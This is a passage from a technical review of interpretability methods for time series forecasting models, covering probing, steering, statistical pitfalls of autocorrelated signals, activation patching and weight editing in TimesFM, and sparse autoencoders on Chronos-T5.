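In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced a small forecasting model and steered it only at the final layer. During training, EIDOS predicts its own representation of the coming values as well as the values themselves, which the authors expected to organise its activations better. Their probes read only the last time step and compared rising with falling lines and sine waves with white noise, using 1,000 pairs of series for each comparison. EIDOS separated rising from falling lines strongly by the last of its six layers, Chronos-2 needed twelve layers for a comparable separation, and Moirai 2 hardly separated them. The last time step is an odd choice for testing trends, because a rising line ends above its average and a falling one below it, so the last value alone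 is enough to tell them apart.

For steering, Zhou and colleagues took the difference between the class medians at the final layer, scaled it to length 1, and added it with a strength proportional to the average length *E* of that model's activations:

$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha E\,\frac{\mathbf S}{\lVert\mathbf S\rVert},\qquad \alpha=0.2\ \text{or}\ 0.5 .$$

They intervened only at the first step of generation. The trend vector made EIDOS's flat forecast climb, the periodicity vector made it oscillate, and both effects grew smoothly with α. The forecasts from Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 stayed nearly flat. They concluded that features in these two models are only weakly connected to the forecast.

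That result doesn't contradict the earlier steering of Chronos and MOMENT, because the two experiments differ in almost every way. Wiliński and colleagues steered older models at every layer using the full difference between classes, while Zhou and colleagues steered newer models at one layer and set the size of the push from the activations instead of the distance between classes. The effect of steering also depends on which tokens produce the forecast. EIDOS forecasts from the last token of the series, so changing that token directly changes the forecast. In a model that forecasts from separate future tokens, changing the last past token after the final attention layer would have no effect, even if the feature was important in earlier layers. The weak response may therefore be due to where the intervention was made and not to the model's features.

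Intervening at a single layer can change what older models forecast. *time2time* (2025) took layer-8 activations from a calm market period in Toto and Chronos and replaced their statistics with those from a crash. The models then forecast crashes, and the reverse swap made their forecasts calmer. Later layers still process a change made at layer 8, unlike one made at the final layer. Steering Chronos-2 at each layer in turn, and comparing the effects with those of random vectors of the same length, would show whether its trend and periodicity directions affect the forecast at any layer.

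## False findings from slow signals in neural recordings

Neuroscientists who study single neurons use a method close to linear probing. They record a neuron over a few hundred trials of a task, regress its activity on a variable of interest, and conclude that the neuron represents the variable if the fit is statistically significant. Several studies used this method to look for action values in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular choice, such as the left arm of a maze. Depending on the significance threshold, the studies reported that 10 to 40% of striatal neurons represent action values.

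Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the standard analysis would find action-value neurons even if there were none. They simulated a learner that chose between two actions for about 174 trials while the reward probabilities changed from block to block. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task. The standard analysis counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity correlates significantly with exactly one of the two action values. With two tests at the 5% level, just under 10% of the unrelated neurons should pass, but 42% did. The share was the same among simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

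Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein got similar results with real neurons when they compared the simulated learner's action values with recordings from animals that had never seen its task. The analysis found action values in 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% of neurons from the basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce these false findings.

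Their remedy was to compare each neuron's fit to the action values from its own session with its fit to those from other sessions. They applied this test to basal ganglia neurons from an earlier study of reward learning, using each session's real action values. The share of neurons classified as encoding action values fell from 32% to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The stricter test still detected 29% of the simulated neurons that did encode action values, so a general loss of sensitivity doesn't explain the drop.

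Shin, Jang and colleagues, whose group had published some of the original findings, disagreed. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), they reanalysed their own recordings with several stricter tests. Even when they swapped sessions, more neurons passed than chance predicts in several areas, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that swapping sessions can be too strict, because their sessions all used the same four reward settings, blocks of about 40 trials, and a better side that switched at every new block. Action values from one session therefore resembled those from another, or their mirror image, and a genuine action-value neuron could fit both. The two groups still disagree about how many action-value neurons there are, but both found that the standard test identifies too many.

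### Why slow signals correlate by chance

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, that is 6.45 standard errors from zero, which would practically rule out coincidence. But the formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's, which is far from true of either series.

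Yule explained the effect with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which have zero correlation over a full cycle. Over a short stretch, both are almost straight lines, so their correlation is close to +1 or −1. Yule found that for every stretch shorter than a full cycle, the most common correlations are those farthest from the true value of zero. A 512-hour window covers about 6% of a year, so two unrelated yearly cycles would nearly always look strongly correlated inside it.

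The size of the effect is easy to derive for AR(1) series. Take two independent series, *x* and *y*, each with mean zero, variance 1 and coefficient φ, so that values *k* steps apart have correlation φ^*k*. Their sample correlation *r* is roughly the average of the products *x_t y_t*. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}E[x_sx_t]\,E[y_sy_t]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s,t}\varphi^{2|s-t|}\approx\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\varphi^{2k}\Big)=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

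Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, calculated this variance exactly for series of different lengths. For φ = 0.1, *n* times the variance approaches 1.0202 as the series get longer, which matches the formula.

With φ = 0.95 and *n* = 500, the standard deviation of *r* is about 0.20. The usual formula, 1/√*n*, gives 0.045, so a 5% test treats any correlation beyond ±0.088 as significant. The correlation between two unrelated series falls outside that range about two-thirds of the time. The 500 time steps carry as much information about the correlation as 26 independent samples.

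A longer recording doesn't lower the rate of false findings, which stays at two in three because the true standard deviation and the assumed one shrink by the same factor. Sampling more often raises the rate. If the 500 values are hourly, readings of the same signals every 15 minutes give 2,000 values with φ = 0.987. The true standard deviation is still about 0.20, but the threshold falls to 0.044, and false findings rise to 82%. For random walks, the correlation doesn't converge to zero as the recording gets longer. Its variance approaches 0.2405, as Ernst and Huang note, so a correlation of 0.5 between two unrelated random walks is common at any length.

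If the two series have different coefficients, the product of the coefficients replaces φ² in the formula. If either coefficient is zero, the usual test is correct, however slowly the other series changes. An experimenter who can randomise the label independently at every time step therefore avoids the problem.

### Probes on one long recording

Suppose a researcher runs a year of the imaginary city's electricity demand through a forecasting model and trains a probe to predict the price of gas from the activations. Both change slowly, so the calculation above applies, and the model's many dimensions make a chance fit even easier. In a large-sample approximation, ten unrelated activations with φ = 0.95 together fit about a third of the variance of an equally slow label over 500 steps, and a hundred fit close to 90%. With independent samples, they would fit 2% and 20%. A probe on all 1,024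 dimensions of the largest Chronos-T5 can fit any 500 labels perfectly.

Overlapping windows weaken the usual protection against overfitting, which is testing on held-out data. If a new 512-hour window starts every hour, neighbouring windows share 511 of their 512 values. In a random split with 80% of windows for training, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The price of gas barely changes in an hour, so a probe can score well by giving each test window the label of a nearly identical training window.

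To remove the overlap, the researcher can train on the first part of the year, test on the last part, and discard enough windows in between that the two sets share no values. With a 512-hour window, the first test window must start at least 512 hours after the last training window does. If the label also depends on the following day, the gap must be 24 hours longer. Splitting one window's tokens between the training and test sets does not remove the overlap, because attention has already moved information between them.

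Even then, slow drift can carry over from one part of the recording to the next. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) measured how often this leads to false findings. He simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and an unrelated label that either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or drifted continuously. For the three kinds of cross-validation in the table, a false finding means that predictions on held-out trials beat a constant guess.

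| Method | False findings, switching label | False findings, drifting label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random time points | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, continuous blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier blocks | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Training only on past trials prevented false findings for the switching label but not for the drifting one. A gap between training and test trials would remove any values they share, but Harris's trials shared none, so the false findings came from the drift alone.

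A control with random weights can't rule out a false finding. An untrained network fed the same slow input also produces slow activations, which can correlate by chance with an unrelated slow signal, such as the price of gas. If the pretrained network scores higher, that may be only because its activations drift more slowly.

### Tests that allow for drift

The most direct remedy is to split the data by whole series. The researcher trains the probe on some cities, tests it on others without changing its weights, and counts cities rather than hours as the sample size. A coincidence in one city is unlikely to recur in another unless their recordings cover the same dates. Fifty cities recorded over the same year have the same holidays and gas prices and much the same seasons, so a coincidence the probe learned from the training cities can also appear in the test cities. Splitting by time as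 well as by city removes the shared dates, but a seasonal pattern can still recur.

With only one recording, the researcher can shift the labels in time. If the activations really track the label, they should predict the label at the same moment better than the label from some other moment. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, turned this idea into a test with a guaranteed error rate. For a 5% test it works as follows:

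1. Cut 19 steps from each end of the activations and keep the middle.
2. Fit the probe to the labels from the same time steps and record its error.
3. Slide the labels by 1 to 19 steps in each direction, refitting the probe each time, for 38 more fits.
4. Report a relationship only if the unshifted fit beats all 38 others.

Among any 20 consecutive positions, at most one can beat every other position within 19 steps of it, because two such positions would each have to beat the other. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the unshifted position is no more likely than any other to do this, so its chance is at most 1 in 20.

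This argument requires the labels to be stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour doesn't depend on when the recording started. A price that rises every year isn't stationary. The shifts also have to be long enough for the label to change. The price of gas may hardly move in 19 hours, but the proof also holds for shifts of several days at a time if the recording is long enough. If a label has a daily cycle, shifting it by exactly 24 hours gives almost the same labels, so the test can miss a real relationship because the shifted labels fit the recording as well as the originals do. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, developed another test for stationary data because they considered the conditions for existing nonparametric tests either restrictive or unclear.

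A circular shift keeps all the data, because the researcher moves the labels forward and puts the ones that fall off the end back at the beginning. If demand started the year at 900 megawatts and ended it at 1,100, the shifted series drops suddenly by 200 megawatts where the ends meet. Smooth activations can't follow that drop, so the shifted fits are worse and the real one looks better than it should. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced far more false findings than linear shifts.

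Swapping labels between recordings, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did, avoids artificial jumps. The researcher fits each city's activations to its own labels and adds up the errors, then repeats this with the labels reassigned among the cities in other orders. Harris recommends at least five recordings; five give 120 possible orders. If all the cities follow the same calendar, the swapped labels are nearly the same as the originals, and the test misses real relationships, as Shin and colleagues argued for their sessions. The test can also give a false positive. If sensors deteriorated in some cities and the labels there also became less reliable, the original pairing could fit best for that reason alone.

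Phase randomisation builds artificial labels, called surrogates, from the real ones. A Fourier transform splits the label series into waves, the researcher gives each wave a random starting point, and the inverse transform adds them up again. The new series has the same strength at every frequency but no link to the activations at particular moments. However, each wave fits a whole number of times into the recording, so the new series must end near where it began and cannot reproduce a steady rise. The method also turns a label that switches between two values into one that varies continuously. The surrogates are then harder or easier to fit than the original for reasons unrelated to whether the activations encode the label.

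Harris found many false positives with this method, while Shin and colleagues found the correct rate of about 5%, probably because they simulated different kinds of neurons. Shin and colleagues used firing rates with φ = 0.8, whose autocorrelation drops to 0.11 after ten trials. Harris's neurons drifted over the whole session, and the ends of the recording matter most when the drift is that slow.

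The safest method can be used when the experimenter generated the label at random. Harris calls it the pseudosession method, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* applies it to the side on which a stimulus appeared. A researcher could do the same with a forecasting model by adding level shifts to a real recording at random times and running the model once. The researcher would then draw many other sets of times from the same distribution and refit the probe to each. If the activations carry no information about the shifts, the real times should be no easier to predict than the others.

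### What the tests can establish for a forecasting model

A neuron may be unrelated to the label a researcher chooses, but a forecasting model's activations are usually related to any label computed from its input window, such as the recent slope, because they are computed from that window too. A shift test would often correctly detect this relationship, but it would not show whether the network computed the slope or merely passed on the input values. The tests are most useful when the label comes from outside the window, as the price of gas does.

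To test whether the activations add anything to the raw input, the researcher has to account for a third series, the input itself, which is related to both the activations and the label. Harris calls this a much harder problem because neither pseudosessions nor swapped sessions apply directly. He offers an approximate test that requires several repetitions of the experiment.

The tests also do not identify which of several related features a probe has found. In another simulation by Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, the neurons encoded only the probability of choosing an action, and the learner never calculated action values. The standard analysis still classified 38% of the neurons as action-value neurons. Similarly, a probe for the trend in a window can pick up the window's last value instead.

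Autocorrelation is a smaller problem for the synthetic probing studies of Chronos and MOMENT. If a researcher generates 1,000 series independently and reduces each to one vector and one label, the researcher has 1,000 independent samples, however smooth each series is. Pandey and colleagues did this and tested their probes on held-out series, which is the first remedy above. Shift tests and surrogates would add little to that design.

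The problem returns if the researcher treats every patch as a separate sample. With 1,000 series of 16 patches each, there are 16,000 rows but only 1,000 independent labels. If a unit's activations at different patches of the same series have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of its correlation with the label is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 times what the usual formula assumes. A test at the 5% level would then give false positives for half of all unrelated units. Averaging over the patches first, or splitting and testing by series, restores the 5% false positive rate.

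## Activation patching in a speech classifier and in TimesFM

Activation patching changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them, so patching can show which parts of the network an output depends on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) applied patching to a small transformer that identifies people by their voices.

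The dataset, JapaneseVowels, contains recordings of nine men saying the vowels "a" and "e". Each recording has 7 to 29 short frames, with 12 numbers describing the sound in each, and the software pads or cuts every recording to 25 frames. The classifier passes the frames through three convolutional layers and three transformer layers with eight attention heads each, then assigns a probability to each speaker. After training on 270 recordings, it correctly labelled all but nine of 370 test recordings, an accuracy of 97.57%.

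Kalnāre and colleagues called a recording clean if the classifier gave the correct speaker a probability above 95%, and corrupt if it chose the wrong speaker or gave the correct one less than 50%. They paired clean and corrupt recordings from the same speaker. The main experiment used two recordings of speaker 2. The classifier identified the speaker with near certainty in recording 33, the clean one. In recording 44, the corrupt one, it gave speaker 2 a probability of only 10.7% and chose speaker 3. The researchers copied activations from the run on recording 33 into the run on recording 44 and measured how much the probability of speaker 2 rose.

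### From whole layers to single time steps

Copying the outputs of all eight heads in the first layer raised the probability by 0.89, from 0.107 to about 0.997. The same patch raised it by 0.87 in the second layer and 0.82 in the third. Kalnāre and colleagues concluded that the first layer carries the strongest causal signal, but patching any one of the three layers almost fully restores the probability, so the experiment barely distinguishes their effects.

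Large effects are unsurprising here, because each patch inserts much of what the network computed about a recording it already classifies correctly. A useful control would be to patch in activations from a clean recording of speaker 5. If the classifier then chose speaker 5, the patch would be transferring whatever answer the clean run had reached. That would show that the heads carry information about the speaker, but it would not explain what went wrong in recording 44.

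The table shows how patching each first-layer head on its own changed the probability, for the main pair and for a second pair in the paper's appendix.

| Head | Main pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.44 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| 4 | +0.54 | +0.09 |
| 5 | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| 6 | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| 7 | +0.58 | +0.12 |

In the main pair, head 6 had the largest effect and brought the probability to 0.79. Kalnāre and colleagues write that five heads each raise it above 0.78, but in their heat map only head 6 does. The other four bring it to between 0.51 and 0.69, which is still enough to correct the label. The eight heads' gains add up to 3.40, but a probability that starts at 0.107 can rise by at most 0.893, so the gains can't be read as shares of the total.

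Kalnāre and colleagues then patched head 6 one time step at a time. The largest gains came at steps 1, 16, 21 and 23, and none exceeded 0.064. The 25 single-step gains add up to 0.43, less than the 0.68 from patching the whole head. They attribute the difference to nonlinear synergies between positions.

The shape of the probability scale can account for the difference without any synergy. A softmax turns scores into probabilities along an S-shaped curve, so the same increase in score raises a probability of 0.5 much more than a probability of 0.1. Log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), remove this effect. On that scale, patching the whole head gives a gain of 3.4, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains at the 25 positions (about 3.9). Patching experiments on classifiers should therefore report log-odds or the raw scores before the softmax.

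### A causal graph from one pair

Three layers, eight heads and 25 time steps give 600 possible single patches. Kalnāre and colleagues ranked them by effect and applied the strongest together. The top five brought the probability of speaker 2 to 0.54, adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48, and the top ten brought it to 0.74.

They turned the top five patches into a causal graph. For each patch, one arrow runs from a time step to an attention head and another from that head to speaker 2. The strongest path runs from step 21 through head 7 of the first layer. They also drew a denser graph that includes every head whose own patch added at least 0.10 and every time step that added at least 0.01 through one of those heads.

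Each arrow from a time step to a head comes from patching the head's output at that position, after attention has mixed in information from other positions. The three convolutions before the first attention layer, with widths of 5, 3 and 3, have also spread each frame over nine positions. An arrow from step 21 therefore doesn't mean that the head used the sound in frame 21. Testing that would require patching the input frame, or the head's keys and values at that position.

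Both graphs rank components, but neither has arrows between heads, so they don't show whether a head in the third layer depends on one in the first. Activation patching can test this if the researcher lets a change in the earlier head reach the later one and holds every other route fixed.

If recordings 33 and 44 differ in length, a late position such as step 21 could be speech in one and padding in the other. A patch there might then transfer information about the recording's length as well as the sound of the voice. Using pairs of equal length would rule this out.

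Each graph is based on one pair of recordings. In the second pair, from speaker 3, patching the whole first layer again had the largest effect, raising the probability from 0.185 to 0.855. This supports the finding that the first layer matters most, though the third layer now had a larger effect than the second. The ranking of heads mostly changed. Patching head 3 had the largest effect, while patching head 0 or 5, which had corrected the label in the main pair, now slightly lowered the probability. Heads 6 and 7 stayed in the top three, but the rank correlation between the two pairs' columns in the table is only 0.13.

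The bachelor's thesis behind the paper, *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), includes a graph for another misclassified recording of speaker 2. Only one of that graph's five strongest patches, at step 17 in head 3 of the first layer, also appears in the main graph, so the graph depends on the recording even when the speaker is the same. As future work, Kalnare proposes repeating the analysis systematically across many pairs.

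Neither work reports applying the patches found on one pair to another, which would test whether the graph holds beyond the pair it came from. This would require little work for the speech classifier, which made only nine errors. If patching the same five positions and heads corrected most of the other eight errors, and patching five random ones did not, the graph would describe the classifier and not just recording 44.

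### Tracing and repairing an attack on TimesFM 2.5

Two master's projects at San José State University applied patching to TimesFM 2.5, a much larger model that forecasts instead of classifying. In *Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model*, Nagabhushan (2026) used electricity load data from a public collection and corrupted the input with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the input, using the model's gradients to make the forecast worse. Nagabhushan then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, layer by layer, and measured how much of the clean forecast returned.

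Patching the residual stream restored the forecast at nearly every layer. Patching the MLPs had a weaker effect, which consistently peaked in the upper middle layers. The residual-stream result is little help in finding where in the network the forecast is computed. Copying the residual stream at every token gives all later layers exactly what they received in the clean run, so the network has to produce the clean forecast whichever layer is patched. Only patching single tokens, or single components such as the MLPs, can narrow down the location.

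Nagabhushan used the trace to choose a layer and changed its weights by rank-one model editing, which Meng and colleagues developed for language models alongside causal tracing. The method treats an MLP's output matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value when given a key. Let **k** be the key that the attacked input produces and **v**\* the output that would give the clean forecast. The edited matrix is

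$$W'=W+\frac{(\mathbf v^*-W\mathbf k)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf k)^{\top}}{\mathbf k^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf k},$$

where *C* summarises which keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying *W*′ by **k** gives exactly **v**\*. For a different key **k**′, the output changes in proportion to **k**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**′, so keys unlike **k** are barely affected.

One such edit reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 26 and preserved the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Nagabhushan found similar improvements on several other electricity series. Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, attacked only the quarter of a 1,024-step input to which the forecast was most sensitive. A single edit then reduced the error by factors of 96 to 860 on four series.

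The edits undid most of the damage, since a 26-fold reduction leaves less than 4% of the squared error. But the size of the reduction also depends on how much damage the attack did. An error that falls from 26 to 1 and one that falls from 0.26 to 0.01 both improve 26-fold, but only the second might leave a usable forecast. To tell how much accuracy returned, we would need the absolute error before the attack, after it and after the edit.

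A successful edit also doesn't confirm that the trace found the right layer. The formula guarantees the chosen output for the chosen key in whichever layer the researcher edits, so the edit can succeed in any layer where some value **v**\* leads to the clean forecast. In language models, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. A fair test would be to make the same kind of edit in every layer of TimesFM and check whether it works better in the traced layer than in the others.

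Achar found that the same edit also repaired the damage from two other attacks, and concluded that the correction is structural. But all three attacks follow the sign of the same gradient, one in a single step and the other two in many smaller steps. They probably produce similar keys in the edited layer, and if so, the formula predicts that one edit will work for all of them. Testing the edit on random noise or a faulty sensor would be more independent.

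### Why a signal is hard to corrupt

A researcher can often make a contrasting pair of prompts for a language model by replacing a word or two. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Both sentences are ordinary text, and no other word reveals the original answer. Kalnare notes that values in a time series, unlike words, have no meaning on their own, which makes contrasting pairs harder to construct.

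One difficulty is that neighbouring values carry much of the same information. Suppose a researcher deletes one value from an AR(1) series with variance 1 and φ = 0.95. The best linear guess from the values on either side is

$$\hat x_t=\frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi^2}\,(x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}),\qquad \text{error variance}=\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}\approx0.05 .$$

The neighbouring values therefore account for 95% of the missing value's variance. If the series also has a daily cycle, earlier days account for some of the rest. Restoring the deleted value's activations would then hardly change the forecast, even in a model that relies on that part of the day, because deleting the value removed almost no information.

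A stronger corruption could add noise to a whole patch, but the input may then be unlike anything in the training data. In the same series, neighbouring values typically differ by about 0.32. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises this to about 1.45, making a smooth signal jagged. If patching a layer restores the forecast, that layer may carry the lost information, or it may be where the unfamiliar input disrupts the network. Adversarial attacks make this problem worse because they search for the change that damages the forecast most. Tracing an attack through the network shows how that damage spreads, which may have little to do with how the model normally forecasts.

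Instance normalisation adds a difficulty with no counterpart in text. Take a window of 512 values with mean 0 and variance 1, and add a spike of 20 to one value that was previously 0. The new mean is 20/512, or about 0.04, and the new standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{1+\frac{20^2}{512}-\Big(\frac{20}{512}\Big)^2}\approx1.33 .$$

Dividing by 1.33 shrinks all the other values by about 25% before they reach the model. The researcher changed one value in one patch, but all 16 patches of 32 values enter the network with different numbers. Copying clean activations into the patch with the spike leaves the other 15 corrupted, and their changes could be mistaken for information that attention carried from the spike.

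The problem also occurs at the output. If the researcher copies every activation from the clean run, the network produces the clean forecast in normalised units, but the software converts it back with the corrupted window's statistics, multiplying it by 1.33 and adding 0.04. The forecast's swings are then a third too large, even though the patch restored every activation. To avoid this, the researcher can compare forecasts before the conversion, or use the clean window's mean and standard deviation for both runs.

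The size of the effect depends on the spike and on the scaling method. A spike in this window has to stay below about 3.2 to keep the other values within 1% of their original size. In Chronos-T5, the mean absolute value of normally distributed data would rise only from about 0.80 to 0.84, so the other values would shrink by 5%, and the spike would land beyond the highest bin. In the t0 models, which scale by a running mean and spread, only values after the spike would shrink.

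### Pairs that differ in one parameter

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, alter a time series by changing a parameter of the process that generates it while keeping the random noise the same. They argue that editing observed values is the wrong intervention because trend, seasonality and autocorrelation belong to the process that generates all the values. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on six artificial processes, with 50 draws of the noise for each setting. Both models' forecasts tended to be more persistent than the series they continued. The study examined only inputs and forecasts, but a series and its altered version could supply the two runs for activation patching.

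The noise in their AR(1) process always has variance 1, so the series has variance 1/(1 − φ²), which is 1 for φ = 0 and about 25 for φ = 0.98. After instance normalisation, the same noise enters the network about five times smaller in the φ = 0.98 series than in the φ = 0 series. Patching between the two series would therefore mix the effects of autocorrelation and scaling.

Pairs with matched mean and variance avoid this, and the way to match them depends on the feature:

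- *Frequency.* Two waves of equal amplitude that complete 18 and 21 cycles in a 512-step window both have mean 0 and the same variance. The researcher adds the same noise to both, after removing any part of it that correlates with either wave.
- *Trend.* Changing the slope changes the variance, so the researcher reverses its sign instead. A rising and a falling line with the same noise have equal variance, provided the noise has no trend of its own.
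- *Autocorrelation.* The researcher sets the noise variance to 1 − φ², so that both series have variance 1 on average, and then standardises each window to remove the remaining difference. The noise now differs in size between the two, because equal noise and equal variance are incompatible here.

With a pair *A* and *B*, the effect of a patch from *A* into *B* can be measured on the whole forecast:

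$$R=\frac{(\hat{\mathbf y}_{\text{patched}}-\hat{\mathbf y}_B)\cdot(\hat{\mathbf y}_A-\hat{\mathbf y}_B)}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf y}_A-\hat{\mathbf y}_B\rVert^2}.$$

A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that turns *B*'s forecast into *A*'s scores 1. If the two forecasts are almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and *R* is meaningless. *R* is therefore useful only when the model's forecast changes with the parameter, which it often doesn't.

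In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how forecasts respond to a parameter change, using pairs of series that shared their noise and differed in one parameter. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the forecast of an ideal observer who knows the process. A score of 1 means the changes match in the expected direction, and a negative score means the model's forecast moved the wrong way. Linear probes recovered most parameters almost as well as the ideal observer could, but the median response score across nine models and seven processes was only 0.46. Three models' forecasts moved the wrong way when the slope changed. TimesFM 2.5 scored 0.92 for slope, 0.46 for frequency and 0.28 for a brief pulse, so slope is the safest parameter to start with when patching it.

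Yang and colleagues also edited the activations directly, using the model's gradients to find a small change that would produce the right response. They found a layer where this worked for all 63 combinations of model and process. But when they changed the input, the activations moved in a direction nearly unrelated to the edit (median cosine similarity 0.028). So an edit, like steering, can succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use. This is another reason not to treat the successful weight edits in TimesFM as evidence of where the model stores information.

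### An Autoformer with assigned components

Even with good pairs, researchers can't check whether patching finds the right component in a pretrained forecaster, because nobody knows which one that is. A model whose components were assigned roles during training would allow at least a partial check. *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) builds one from the Autoformer, a forecasting transformer that matches stretches of a series by autocorrelation instead of ordinary attention.

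They divided one encoder layer into three components. Training pushed the first to resemble the forecasts of a simple autoregressive model and the second to resemble the hour of day, and left the third free. The training loss was

$$\mathcal L=0.7\,\mathcal L_{\text{forecast}}+0.3\,\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{AR}}+\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{hour}})\Big),$$

where CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, measures from 0 to 1 how similar two sets of representations are. They also removed the residual connection around the components, so information couldn't bypass them. They made two versions, with the components in either the attention heads or the feed-forward network.

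They tested the model with a form of activation patching. They gave it electricity data with timestamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours, then replaced the hour-of-day component's activations with those from the correct timestamps. This reduced the error at every shift in the feed-forward version, bringing it close to the original level, but made the forecasts worse at small shifts in the attention version. Yet the attention version's hour component had a similarity of 0.99 to the hour of day, compared with 0.77 in the feed-forward version, so a component's close match to a concept does not guarantee that patching it will improve the forecasts.

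The wrong timestamps are also an unusually well-controlled corruption because they change only the stated time. The electricity readings stay the same, and so do their mean, variance and neighbouring values. A researcher who didn't know the assignments could patch every component in turn and see whether the hour component stood out.

However, the first and third components may also represent the hour. The training loss rewards the second component for doing so but doesn't penalise the others, and an autoregressive forecast of electricity demand already has a daily cycle. If patching also identified the first or third component, the researcher would have to remove the hour information from that component and repeat the test before calling the result a mistake.

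## Sparse autoencoders trained on Chronos

Probes and patches test features that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as a slope or a daily cycle. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of candidate features, and the researcher then works out what each one responds to. Mishra presents *Dissecting Chronos* as the first use of this method on a time series foundation model. He concludes that Chronos-T5 relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than on recognising periodic patterns, but the paper's own figures give reasons to doubt that conclusion.

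### Training a TopK autoencoder

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest latents at each token. It reconstructs an activation **x** as **x̂**, the sum of those latents' dictionary vectors **w**_j, each multiplied by the latent's strength *z_j*, plus a fixed offset. The difference **x** − **x̂** is the reconstruction error, which is never exactly zero in practice.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues developed this recipe for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Earlier autoencoders limited the number of active latents by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. This penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. If a single latent of length 1 has a true strength of *a*, the autoencoder minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z* by giving it a strength of *z* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 1, a trend of strength 3 would come out as 2.5. TopK avoids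 this bias because it has no penalty, but it activates the same number of latents at every token, whether the series is flat or crashing.

In large dictionaries, many latents also tend to die, meaning that they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and giving dead latents a separate training task.

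### 392 removals in Chronos-T5

Mishra trained six autoencoders on the largest Chronos-T5: after encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, after decoder blocks 11 and 23, and at the output of decoder block 11's attention to the encoder. Blocks count from 0, so encoder block 23 is the last of 24. Mishra trained each one on activations from about 100,000 windows. Using a dictionary eight times as wide as the activation vector assumes superposition. Better reconstruction from a larger dictionary would not confirm superposition because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing any structure.

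Mishra ran synthetic series with known trends, cycles, level shifts, frequencies and noise through the model, then labeled each latent with the property its activity correlated with most strongly, or "unknown" if no correlation passed a threshold.

Mishra then removed latents one at a time while Chronos-T5 forecast the next 64 steps of series from the ETT electricity data. Each removal set one latent's strength to zero, decoded the rest, and put the result in place of the original activation. The measure of damage was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a whole forecast distribution against the value *y* that occurred:

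$$\mathrm{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'| .$$

Here *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score according to how spread out the draws are, so that a forecast is credited for expressing uncertainty. A lower CRPS is better. Suppose the model samples 980, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,030 megawatts for the imaginary city, and demand turns out to be 1,020. The average error is 20 and the average distance between two draws is also 20. Half of that distance is subtracted from the error, so the CRPS is 20 − 10 = 10 megawatts. If all the draws are equal, the CRPS is the ordinary absolute error.

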